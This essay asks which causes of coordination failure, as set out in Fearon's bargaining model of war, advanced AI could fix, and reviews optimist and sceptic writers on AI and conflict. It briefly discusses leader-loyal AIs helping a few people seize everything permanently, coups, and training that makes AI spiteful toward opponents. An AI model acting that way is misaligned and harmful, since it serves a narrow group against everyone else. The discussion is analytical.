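# Which Causes of Coordination Failure Advanced AI Could Fix

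## Why rivals miss deals that would suit them both

A coordination failure is an outcome that every party likes less than some other outcome they could have reached together. War is the standard example, because both sides could have agreed to the eventual peace terms without the deaths and destruction. Arms races are also examples, as is a pandemic that spreads because each country left its neighbours to pay for monitoring outbreaks.

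Many writers on the long-term future assume that advanced AI would make such failures rare. In a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, David Bernard describes, and doubts, one version of this view, in which aligned AI (AI that does what its developers or users intend) would reduce nearly every other threat to humanity's survival, including great-power war and engineered pandemics. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* claims that AI could soon help groups find deals and hold each other to them, and so help nations avoid wars.

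Whether AI can help rivals reach such deals depends on what stops them today. A cleverer negotiator helps if nobody has thought of the right deal, but does little on its own if everyone can see the deal and nobody trusts the others to keep it. An AI that faithfully serves one government may also help it bluff. Political scientists who study war have distinguished these obstacles, and most of their tools also apply to pandemics and climate change.

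### The puzzle of war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) began from the fact that wars are costly but still recur. Whatever terms end a war, both sides would have done better to agree to them beforehand and avoid the loss of lives and money. This is true for the winner as well as the loser, even when both governments thought the war worth fighting. So showing that a government expected to gain from war explains very little. An explanation has to show what kept the two governments from finding a settlement they both preferred.

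Several familiar accounts fail that test. One attributes war to anarchy, the absence of any world government that could punish an attacker. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but not why states that can foresee the losses would choose fighting over a bargain.

Fearon's model is small enough to work by hand. States A and B dispute a prize worth 1, say a stretch of territory. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability p and B takes all of it with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A an amount a and costs B an amount b, in the same units as the prize. War is then worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B. A settlement that gives A the share x, and B the rest, beats war for both of them whenever

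p − a < x < p + b.

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side's costs are 0.1. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. The total is 0.8, with the other 0.2 lost to fighting. A gains from any peaceful share above 0.5. B gains from any deal that leaves it more than 0.3, so A's share must be below 0.7. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting, runs from 0.5 to 0.7 for A. Its width is the sum of the two costs.

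The range stays open even when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range moves up to between 0.8 and 1, which leaves B with little, but still better off than it would be after a war. The range narrows when the costs of war fall, and Fearon measures those costs relative to the stakes. A government that cares intensely about the prize therefore has a low cost in this sense, even if it expects heavy casualties.

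The result rests on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, and both sides know that there is one, even if their estimates differ. Second, neither side seeks risk, so each likes a certain half of the prize at least as much as a coin toss for the whole. Third, the prize can be divided as finely as the parties like. Fearon thought the first two assumptions mild, though he allowed that Hitler might be an exception to the second. The third is discussed below.

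If a range of good deals nearly always exists, something must be keeping the parties out of it.

### What each side hides

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight and the other does not. It can prevent a bargain by giving the two sides different estimates of who would win. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A puts its chance of victory at 0.6, while B, which knows things about its army that A does not, puts its own chance at 0.7. If fighting would inflict losses of 0.1 on each side, A will accept no less than 0.5 and B no less than 0.6. Those demands add up to 1.1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

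War can also follow when the two sides agree exactly about the odds. Suppose A again has a 0.6 chance of winning and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, but doesn't know whether the harm B would suffer from fighting is 0.1 or 0.3. If B gives way when it is indifferent, it will concede a demand of 0.7 in either case, but will concede 0.9 only if the harm is 0.3. Otherwise it will fight, which gives A an expected payoff of 0.5. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that the harm is 0.3, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 to A. That is more than the 0.7 it could get safely, so a perfectly rational A demands 0.9 and runs a 40% risk of war.

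Ignorance is only half of this cause. Both sides would gain if the truth came out, but Fearon argues that A cannot simply ask, because B has a reason to misrepresent it. If A demanded less from an opponent who claimed to be resolute, every B would claim to be resolute, and the claim would carry no information. Fearon proved a version of this for his model, in which letting B speak first does not change the risk of war as long as statements carry no penalty and A does not choose its demand at random. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

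To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would avoid, such as mobilising troops or publicly staking its leaders' reputations. These steps can themselves cause the war. Military strength is even harder to reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had a much better idea than Russia did of how well the Japanese army would fight, and was willing to compromise. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was strong, and explaining convincingly how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

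### Promises that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides want fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when neither side is hiding anything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Expecting to meet again doesn't solve the problem, because repeated dealings keep people honest only when a victim can retaliate, and a gunslinger who has been shot dead can't.

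States come close to this position when there is a large advantage in striking first. Suppose the costs are still 0.1 each, and A's chance of winning is 0.75 if A attacks by surprise but only 0.45 if B does. A surprise attack is worth 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 to A, so A will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.65. A surprise attack is worth 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 to B, so B will keep the peace only if A's share is at most 0.55. No share satisfies both conditions. Both governments may know that any split giving A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both of them than a war in which they attack together, but under each of those splits, at least one of them does better by attacking first.

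Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. He noted that the powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thought it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes the other obstacles to agreement harder to overcome.

Another commitment problem arises when the balance of power changes over time. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep to today's terms later, so a rival that expects to become weaker may start a preventive war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces this and the other commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in power. The essay *Freeing Thucydides* proposes AI as the sheriff.

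Free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, can look like a separate trouble, a matter of selfishness among many parties and nothing to do with war. It has the same structure. Suppose that any country can pay 3 to run a disease-surveillance station, and that the warnings from each station are worth 2 to every country, the one that pays included. With two countries, the payoffs (A's first, then B's) are these:

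| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A does not pay** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. By not paying, A saves 3 and loses warnings worth 2, so it comes out ahead by 1 whether or not B pays. B reasons the same way, so neither pays and both end up with 0 when they could each have had 1.

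With ten countries, the waste is much larger, but each country still gains the same amount by dropping out. If all ten pay, each pays 3, receives 20 in warnings and is 17 better off. A country that drops out gets 18. If they all drop out, they all get nothing. Each would sign a treaty that bound the whole group, and each would then gain by breaking it if it could. That is a commitment problem by definition. Nobody is hiding anything, and all ten would still end up with nothing even if they knew everyone's costs and benefits perfectly.

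The number of parties does change the remedies. Two states that deal with each other year after year can respond to cheating by cheating in return. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma of this kind. In the model, a state gains from cheating only until the other side notices and responds, so instantaneous detection and response would remove the gain. This is why verification, which means checking that a party is keeping an agreement, is important. Among ten countries, retaliation is harder to target. A country that shuts its station to punish one defector also takes warnings away from the eight that kept their word. A country can also decline to sign, hoping that the other nine will go ahead without it, and even a perfect enforcer of signed treaties would have no hold on that country.

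### Prizes that do not divide

If A can only get everything or nothing, no possible outcome lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and one side or the other will prefer to fight. Fearon's example of such an indivisible prize is a throne, since two princes cannot both be king of Spain.

Fearon accepted that an indivisible prize could block a deal, but thought this mattered less in practice than hidden information or broken promises. Most disputes have many parts, so a state that yields on one can gain on another. One side can also pay the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when governments treat a prize as indivisible, the reason is usually domestic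 politics. For example, having rival claimants to a throne take turns as king would have broken too many conventions for anyone at home to accept.

Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause. War over an indivisible prize is already a kind of lottery. In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning the whole prize and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A draw with the same odds and no fighting would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both sides would do better. But the loser of the draw would still have an army and a reason to use it, so neither side can rely on the other to accept the result. On this argument, anything that made promises binding would also solve the problem of indivisible prizes, at least where the public at home would accept a draw.

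### Failure to settle on the same deal

Suppose that A and B have no secrets, that any treaty they sign will hold, and that they can divide the territory as finely as they like. They still have to agree on a division between 0.5 and 0.7, and A wants 0.7 while B wants 0.5. This is a distributive problem, in which both sides would prefer any of several deals to no deal but disagree about which to choose. In a 1998 article, Fearon argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with a distributive problem, whether over arms control, trade or the environment, and that most then run into a problem of enforcement.

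The waste in a dispute over shares comes from what the parties do to get a larger share, not from the disagreement itself. Raising A's share from 0.55 to 0.65 takes 0.1 from B, and the total stays at 1. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, as Powell recounts, two parties with full information settle on the first offer, however much each would have liked a larger share.

One thing they do is bluff, which leads back to hidden information. Another is wait. Fearon's 1998 model has only two deals on the table, one better for each state, and each state holds out in the hope that the other will give way. There are no secrets in the model, and long delays can still occur. Write x for A's share under the deal A prefers, y for its share under the deal B prefers, a and b for what each side loses per year without an agreement, and r for the yearly rate at which both discount the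 future. If the dispute does not end at once, the average wait is

(x − y) ÷ (r × [1 + a + b − (x − y)]).

With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, costs of 0.1 each and a discount rate of 5% a year, the wait comes to four years, or ten if the discount rate is 2%. Patient states wait longer because the better deal will benefit them for longer. But patience also makes treaties enforceable, because the threat of future retaliation matters more to a state that cares about the future. Fearon concluded that an institution that makes cooperation last can also give states more reason to fight over the terms. AI could have the same effect if it made treaties last.

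Incompatible commitments do their damage faster. These are binding demands that cannot all be met, made by parties unsure what the others have bound themselves to. Suppose A's government swears to its parliament that it will accept nothing under 0.65, while B's government, unaware of this, swears that it will never settle for less than 0.4. Either promise alone leaves room for a deal, but the two demands add up to 1.05, more than the 1 available, and neither government can now easily back down. The ability to make binding promises, which solves the gunslingers' problem, causes the harm here.

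Sometimes the parties even agree on the best outcome and still miss it, each attacking only because it believes the other is about to. Fearon thought that two governments could talk their way out of this if it were the only problem between them. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that talk may not be enough once AI has upset the old balance. The only peaceful arrangements left may be too complicated and unfamiliar for leaders to recognise or trust in time, or leaders may misread their position and hold out for terms they wrongly think fair.

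### What the model leaves out

These explanations assume that a state makes decisions as one person would and suffers the losses from its own wars. Real states contain ministries, parties and generals who want different things, and leaders can enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. Fearon set that possibility aside, though he thought it very important in practice. Leaders also make mistakes. A rational leader who saw an opponent stand firm in a crisis ought to conclude that the opponent may be stronger than expected, but Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning that way. Disagreements about strength may come more from ordinary error than from secrets. Hidden information and the lack of an enforcer are also always present in world politics, so their presence alone cannot explain why some quarrels end in war and others do not. That depends on how large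 the losses from war would be, how much each side is hiding, and how strong the temptations are in the particular case.

### Four things AI could do to a cause

AI could remove a cause outright. If B could prove its true cost of fighting to A without revealing anything else, the 40% risk of war in the example above would be gone. AI could also make a cause easier to manage. Faster detection reduces what a treaty-breaker gains before the others respond, although they still have to be willing to respond. Some causes might not change. Better forecasts of the next outbreak would not by themselves remove the gain of 1 that each of the ten countries gets by dropping out. AI could also make a cause worse, for example if new weapons raised the reward for a surprise attack. The effect of AI on the same cause may differ between war, pandemics and climate change, and may depend on who has the AI. A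 system that helps A see through B's bluffs removes a danger if B has nothing else to hide, but if it also shows A where B's missiles are, it gives A a reason to strike first.

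## Three views of what aligned AI would do for coordination

Most writers on AI and conflict accept something like Fearon's account of why states fight, but they disagree about what AI would change. Optimists expect AI to give states things they have always lacked, such as an enforcer they all trust or a go-between that can keep their secrets. Sceptics reply that the obstacles to agreement would stop even very able reasoners, or that governments will be slow to use the new tools. Others fear that the race to build powerful AI will start a war before anyone can use AI to prevent one.

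### Why optimists expect the danger to pass

In September 2022 the researcher Carl Shulman wrote that if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The comment, which appears in Pablo's entry on the "time of perils" in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop dangerous germs. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed. Short local supply chains could regrow after a disruption, and settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth. Aligned AI would block misaligned AI. Technology could also keep good policies in place, for instance by having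 the same AI police systems enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

Only that last reason clearly depends on rivals making and keeping a deal. Most of the others would hold even if governments agreed about nothing, and the one about nuclear winter applies only after a nuclear war. Technology can also remove the need to coordinate. In the earlier example of disease surveillance, a station costs a country 3 and brings it warnings worth 2, so each country leaves the job to others. If AI cut the cost to 1.5, every country would gain 0.5 by building its own station, and nobody would need a treaty. So one could share Shulman's optimism about survival and still expect states to bargain about as badly as they do now.

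The essay *Freeing Thucydides* (2026) makes a bolder claim about war itself. It argues that AI could end Thucydides traps, in which a rising power threatens to overtake an established one and the two risk going to war. It credits this idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The essay begins with a commitment problem. States would all gain if they agreed to stop paying for armies, but a country that disarmed would have to trust its neighbours not to take advantage. Groups of states have occasionally built an authority that could hold them to such promises, as the American states did when they gave a federal government control of their armed forces. Rival great powers have never had an authority they would all trust with that much force.

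The essay argues that AI could fill this gap, because an AI in control of weapons might be guaranteed to follow fixed rules more reliably than any human institution. The great powers could then give up their armed forces in exchange for the best terms they could get. They would not need a single grand treaty, according to the essay, because small agreements would grow into larger ones. Once the first agreements began to work, each government would rather rule out force permanently than leave the balance of power open to a later challenge.

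For this to work, AIs must be able to construct such a deal and leaders must trust them. The essay discusses three reasons for doubt. Inspecting an AI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, does not by itself show what it will do. If two rivals trained a new AI together, either might have sabotaged it. Any tool used to check an AI would also need checking. But the parties can accept a deal without being certain it will hold, as long as it beats the alternative. In the running example, B would get 0.3 from a war. It should accept a settlement worth 0.4 if it thinks the settlement has more than a 75% chance of holding, even if it would get nothing otherwise. On the question of trust, the essay predicts that armies and economies will by then run largely on AI, so leaders will already depend on the systems that recommend the deal.

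This makes a good case that the powers would want such a deal, but a weaker case that they would reach one in time. The essay concedes that faster change makes promises harder to rely on, and that one country might win a decisive advantage while the others were still working out how to verify a deal. A commenter objected that higher stakes could make the fear of losing unbearable, so that the rivals would fight instead of negotiating. The resulting peace might also be a bad one, since the terms would favour whoever was strong when the parties signed. If the AIs were loyal to particular leaders instead of their countries, those leaders could agree to take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

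*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a narrower job for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. It would prevent invasions, genocides and bioterrorist attacks, and leave smaller crimes and disputes to national governments. States would have to give up less, but they would still have to trust the superintelligence to stop an invasion.

Forethought makes a nearer-term case based on six tools, which it lists roughly from most to least achievable with present technology. The table's last column gives the obstacle each tool mainly addresses.

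| Tool | What it would do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Fast facilitation | Interview up to 300 people separately and propose a decision they could all live with | Large discussions are slow and costly |
| Automated negotiation | Let AI delegates look for a deal through a neutral AI mediator | Good deals are hard to find, partly because each side hides things |
| Cheap arbitration | Settle disputes over what an agreement requires | Broken promises |
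| Background networking | Introduce people who could help each other | Possible partners never meet |
| Structured transparency | Compare an institution's public claims with its internal records | Hidden information |
| Confidential monitoring | Check that a party is keeping a deal without revealing its secrets | Broken promises |

In Fearon's model, the parties have already met and know what deals are available, so several of the easier tools remove obstacles that the model leaves out. Those obstacles are real, especially in talks among many countries over many issues, and removing them could help a lot, but they did not keep A and B from agreeing on a share between 0.5 and 0.7. Confidential monitoring, the tool with the most obvious use in arms control, comes last on the list. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes negotiation would need, and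 expects diplomats to adopt these tools later than businesses do.

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) has a modest aim. It describes a world in which people avoid unforced errors and outcomes that nobody wants, but may still disagree deeply about values and may still fail. Forethought wants people to use near-term AI to coordinate better now, so that they can get through the arrival of more powerful AI. In the usual optimistic story, aligned AI arrives first and then fixes coordination. Without coordination, Forethought expects competition to push developers to move as fast as possible, even if all of them would be safer going slowly.

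Tools that help people trust each other would also help people with bad aims. Forethought lists collusion between AI companies and coups by small groups among the dangers. Plotters also have to find each other and keep their promises, and their difficulty doing this protects everyone else. Forethought thinks the benefits will probably outweigh the harms for some versions of the tools, but it doesn't claim to know which.

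### What depends on the optimists being right

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a simple model to ask how much humanity's prospects depend on whether risk falls. Let r be the chance of extinction in each century, and count a century only if humanity survives it. If r never changes, the expected number of centuries is

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r.

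At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to survive 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries. Under the time of perils hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the dangerous period. If the danger lasts one century and the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, humanity has a 0.8 chance of surviving the first century, and the survivors can expect another 0.999 ÷ 0.001 = 999 centuries. The expected total is 0.8 + 0.8 × 999 = 800 centuries.

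The same assumption changes the value of acting now. Suppose someone could reduce this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If later centuries stay as dangerous as this one, the reduction adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future. If the risk later drops to 0.1% per century, it adds 20 centuries, or 200 times as much. People who think that preventing extinction matters far more than anything else therefore hold a view that depends heavily on the claim that something will lower the risk, and many of them expect aligned AI to do it.

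How quickly and how far the risk falls both matter. Applying Thorstad's formula to other cases, still with a 20% risk during the dangerous period, gives these expected futures in centuries:

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 0.1% per century | Later risk of 1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 800 | 80 |
| 5 centuries | 330 | 35 |
| 10 centuries | 111 | 14 |
| 20 centuries | 15 | 5 |

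The right-hand column shows why a single cause of conflict that AI fails to fix could matter so much. If AI ended pandemics and climate disasters but left a risk of 1% a century, mostly from war, the expected future after one dangerous century would be 80 centuries. It would be 800 centuries if the risk were 0.1%, but AI would have to deal with nearly every source of it to get it that low.

Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis is probably false. He examines the hopes that people will grow wiser, that richer societies will buy more safety, and that settling space will protect humanity. He sets the argument from AI aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper, but two of his objections concern coordination. Safety from extinction is a shared benefit, so each country would rather leave the spending to others, and even a very rich world might buy too little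 of it. He also doubts that greater unity would be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to act for all of humanity, he thinks it would value reducing the risk at most twenty times as much, because it would be looking after twenty times as many people. This is a good objection to the hope that governments will come to care more, but it is weaker against binding rules, since a ban that everyone had to obey could bring a danger close to zero even if each signatory cared only a little.

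Shulman puts the chance of reaching a lasting safe state at more than half, and argues that this is nearly as good as certainty when measured in powers of ten. The arithmetic supports this. If humanity has an even chance of reducing the risk to 0.1% per century after the first century, and otherwise stays at 20%, the expected future is about 402 centuries. Even a 1% chance gives about 12 centuries, compared with 4 if there is no chance of improvement, so the figure stays close to 4 only if lasting safety is almost certain never to come.

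Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examines the same belief by listing 18 premises that the case for prioritizing extinction prevention above everything else might need. Six support the claim that the danger is high now, five that AI will reduce it, five that the long future will be good, and two that morality gives that future full weight. If all 18 were necessary and independent, the case would have a 0.00038% chance of being true if each premise had a 50% chance, and a 0.56% chance if each had a 75% chance. Bernard warns against taking these numbers literally. Some of the premises may not be needed, and many would tend to be true together. Dividing almost any prediction into enough steps can also make it look very unlikely.

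The five premises about AI reducing the danger are more useful here than the multiplication. Aligned AI must be able to solve the other threats, it must stop misaligned AI, it must stay aligned indefinitely, bad actors must never control it, and no unforeseen danger can arise that it can't handle. On the first premise, Bernard suspects that great-power war may be harder to prevent than supervolcanoes, though he offers little argument for the comparison. He also suspects that AI could make war even harder to prevent by speeding up arms races. His example from biology is better developed. If deadly germs turn out to be easier to make than to defend against, AI would have to stop people from using them as weapons, and the public might not accept the surveillance involved.

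His premise about bad actors also shows that alignment guarantees little. An AI that is perfectly aligned, in the sense that it obeys its developers, may still help them take a larger share of what exists without making anything for anyone else. That could make the dispute over shares worse.

### Why ability may not be enough

The governments in Fearon's model reason without mistakes and still go to war. Better reasoning would prevent some mistakes by real governments, but it would not remove the obstacles in his model. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this idea to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems that can do most of what people can do. He lists possible causes of coordination failure between such systems and argues informally that the list is complete except for a few implausible cases.

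The argument starts with agents who have no secrets and who correctly predict what the others will do, each choosing its best response. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. In some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is bad. But in 2010 Kalai and colleagues published a theorem showing that if agents can make binding promises of the form "I will cooperate if you do", and can also let a shared lottery choose between outcomes, they can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. So if agents without secrets have only bad equilibria, they must lack either the binding promises or, when the prize cannot be divided, the lottery.

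Agents can also fail to coordinate because they have private information that they can't or won't disclose. Or they may settle into a bad equilibrium even though a good one exists, like two hunters who could catch a stag together but each chase a hare because each expects the other to.

The remaining cause of coordination failure is agents predicting each other wrongly. For example, two drivers speeding towards each other crash because each is confident enough that the other will swerve. An agent might also refuse to cooperate because it fears that the other side punishes cooperators, though Clifton finds this implausible. He concentrates on undisclosed private information, the inability to make binding promises, and miscoordination. His main example of miscoordination is incompatible commitments.

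This list covers only agents who maximise expected utility, meaning they weigh each possible result by its probability and choose the action with the best average. Like Fearon's model, it leaves out confusion and domestic politics. That would be a serious gap in an account of past wars, but it matters less for very able AI, because such an AI should be less prone to confusion than people are and because everything on the list can happen without confusion.

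Clifton agrees with the optimists that AGIs may be much better than people at proving what they know and binding themselves to promises. For example, they might let rivals inspect copies of them, or build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But he gives three reasons why they might fail to do so in practice.

- Making an AI more transparent to its rivals may be slow and difficult. A developer that stopped to do it could fall behind at a critical moment, so early competition may push everyone towards systems that others cannot read.
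- Abilities may arrive in the wrong order. If AI can start a destructive conflict well before it can design successors or examine a rival's inner workings, early systems may be little better than people at solving these problems.
- Some facts may be too complicated to disclose. Whether a vast future civilisation would fight might depend on so many details that nobody could find out without running expensive simulations of it.

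The first two reasons concern the transition, so the optimists could still be right about the long run. The third applies mainly to complex civilisations in the far future and matters less for wars in the next century. Incompatible commitments are a more lasting problem. Clifton argues that even perfect promises and perfect disclosure would not eliminate them, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

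He also warns that making promises somewhat more credible could leave the world worse off than not improving them at all. A small example shows how this could happen. A wants a concession from B worth 0.2 and threatens an attack that would cost A 0.1 and B 0.3. If A cannot bind itself, the threat is empty, because A would lose by carrying it out. B refuses and nothing happens. Now give A an AI system that will carry out the attack automatically if B refuses. B hears plenty of bluffs, so it gives way only when it can confirm that the threat is real. If B can confirm it with probability q, A can expect to gain

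0.2 × q − 0.1 × (1 − q),

which is positive once q is above one third. Below that level, A makes no threat. Just above it, A makes the threat, and there is nearly a two-thirds chance of an attack that neither side wanted. The risk then falls as q rises, and disappears when B can always tell. On this path to a world of perfectly credible commitments, the most dangerous stretch comes just after threats begin to pay. The peace at the end of it is also one in which B always gives in.

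The agents' preferences matter too. Suppose A is somewhat spiteful and values each unit B loses at half a unit of its own. In the running example, where A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 in a war, A now insists on a share of about 0.57 instead of 0.5, because the damage to B partly makes up for its own. This shrinks the bargaining range by a third. If both sides valued the other's losses as highly as their own gains, the range would disappear. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are unlikely but points out that training could produce milder ones. If developers reward an AI for beating its opponents, and not just for doing well, it has a reason to accept a loss when its opponents lose more.

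Slow institutions could also limit what capable AI does for coordination. Its effect on diplomacy may depend more on how fast governments change the way they work than on how fast AI improves. An AI could draft an excellent arms treaty in an afternoon, but ministries, generals and legislatures might still take years to accept it. There is also no known correct answer to check the treaty against.

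This objection is different from Clifton's. The problems on his list would remain even if agents could reorganise themselves instantly, and governments might still take decades to use a solution after solving all of them. An optimist can answer that governments move faster when they are frightened, and *Freeing Thucydides* predicts that the stakes will create pressure for a deal, but that pressure may also push governments towards something other than a deal.

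### Why war might come first

The researcher Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's causes to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and concludes that AI-caused war is more likely than he used to think. One part of his argument is about secrets and the other is about promises.

Satellites can photograph tanks and show roughly how big a data centre is, but they can't show what algorithms are running inside it. Rivals will find it even harder to judge each other's progress if developers keep their best systems to themselves for longer. A government without spies inside the leading project could badly misjudge its position, and would have trouble finding terms that reflected each side's real strength.

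Delaney worries more about promises. He thinks it more likely than not that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody else could stop it from doing what it liked. Only goodwill would make it keep its earlier promises. A rival that saw this coming might start a preventive war while it still had a chance. Delaney stresses that the rival could accept the new technology itself, but not the lack of a guarantee. If the leading country could somehow bind itself to share the wealth and leave others alone, its rivals should much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

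The risk that a state will attack to stop a rival's AI project depends heavily on how quickly a lead in AI becomes a lead in military power. The side willing to bear greater losses has won many wars against a better-armed opponent, as North Vietnam did against the United States. If new weapons take years to design, build and learn to use, rivals have time to catch up or negotiate. Most states could not stop a great power's AI project even if they wanted to, so the danger comes mainly from a few well-armed governments. One of them could decide to attack without being sure that it was about to lose its independence, if it thought this likely enough that waiting looked worse than fighting.

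If institutions adapt slowly, the risk of war depends on whether armies absorb new technology faster than foreign ministries adopt new ways of verifying treaties. An army that took ten years to absorb a new technology would be less frightening to its neighbours, but a foreign ministry that took as long to adopt a new way of verifying treaties would be less able to reassure them.

Delaney's remedies are close to the optimists'. He wants reliable lie detection for leaders who sign treaties, and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. He also wants rivals to know more about each other's progress, although he allows that this could backfire if one learned that the other was further ahead than it had feared. So he and the optimists can agree about what a stable world would look like and still disagree about the chance of getting there, because one country may gain a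 frightening lead before the tools that could reassure its rivals exist.

### Five questions that divide them

One question is whether AI can get rivals to reveal what they hide, given that proof of a state's strength may also show its enemies what to target. Another is whether AI can check that states are keeping an agreement without exposing their other secrets. *Freeing Thucydides* expects that AI could do this checking well enough, while Forethought places confidential monitoring among the more difficult items on its list.

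It is also uncertain whether AI can make promises binding, and Clifton fears that making them only somewhat more binding would do more harm than good. Delaney's argument depends on whether AI will shift power too fast for any deal to hold. Even if AI solved all these problems, the parties would still have to agree on who gets what. An AI that served each side faithfully might help them find a fair split, or might only make each side better at holding out for more.

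## Can AI get rivals to reveal what they hide

Suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.6 and would lose 0.1 of the prize's value by fighting. B would lose 0.05 by fighting if it is tough and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks the two are equally likely. A tough B will concede up to 0.65 of the prize to avoid a war, and a weak B up to 0.9. If A demands 0.65, it gets that for certain. If it demands 0.9, a weak B concedes but a tough B fights, and the war is worth 0.5 to A, so A gets 0.70 on average. A therefore demands 0.9, and half the time there is a war.

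If A knew whether B was tough or weak, there would be no war. A would demand 0.65 from a tough B and 0.9 from a weak one, and B would agree in either case. A's average payoff would rise from 0.70 to 0.775. B would gain nothing, because A makes the only offer and can take all the savings from peace. A tough B would get 0.35, the same as from war, and a weak B would still get 0.1.

Talking first wouldn't help because a weak B would also call itself tough, to get 0.35 instead of 0.1. Fearon gave this reason, and Fey and Ramsay (2010) reach the same result in a similar example in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*

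AI might change this by estimating B's type from evidence that B doesn't control, or by helping B prove its type in a way that a weak B couldn't imitate. Each side might also tell an AI go-between things it wouldn't tell its rival.

### Working it out from outside

Suppose A has an AI system that classifies B as tough or weak and is right 80% of the time in either case. A prefers the safe demand whenever it thinks the chance that B is weak is below 37.5%. If the system reports "tough", that chance is only 20%, so A demands 0.65. War now happens only when B is tough and the system misclassifies it as weak, which is 10% of the time instead of 50%. A system that was right only 60% of the time wouldn't reduce the risk of war, because even after a report of "tough", A would think there was a 40% chance that B was weak and would still demand 0.9.

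Better estimates can also cause wars. If A thinks there is only a 30% chance that B is weak, it makes the safe demand and there is no war. If A then gets the system that is right 80% of the time, a report of "weak" raises that chance to 63%, so A demands 0.9. B is tough but misclassified as weak 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of the time, so the risk of war rises from zero to 14%. A would still want the system, because its average payoff rises from 0.65 to about 0.69. The risk disappears only if the estimates are perfect.

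How accurate the estimates can be depends on what B is hiding. Fey and Ramsay point out that outsiders can often gather facts about who would win a war, or how much oil lies under a disputed territory. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American envoy Robert Gates shared US intelligence and the results of war games with both governments to show them that neither would benefit from a war. But Fey and Ramsay find it hard to imagine how an outsider could learn a leader's private preferences, such as resolve, unless the leader chose to reveal them.

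An AI that had studied everything a leader had said and done might guess the leader's resolve better than a diplomat. But leaders would know that AI was analyzing their records, so a weak government would have a reason to leave a record that made it look tough. Fey and Ramsay make the same point about what a mediator learns from earlier private meetings, where leaders can mislead with later crises in mind. So outside estimates should help more with hidden strength than with hidden resolve.

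### Proving it

If B could prove its type, it might do so without encouragement. Suppose that A and B always split the savings from peace evenly, and that B's cost of fighting is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, each equally likely. If A knew the cost, B would get 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30 respectively. If B says nothing and A goes by the average cost of 0.2, B gets 0.35. The toughest B, whose cost is 0.1, does better by proving its cost and getting 0.40. A can then infer that a silent B has a cost of 0.2 or 0.3, so a silent B gets only 0.325, and the middle type also does better by proving its cost. Only the weakest B gains nothing by proving its cost, so A can infer that a B that stays silent has a cost of 0.3.

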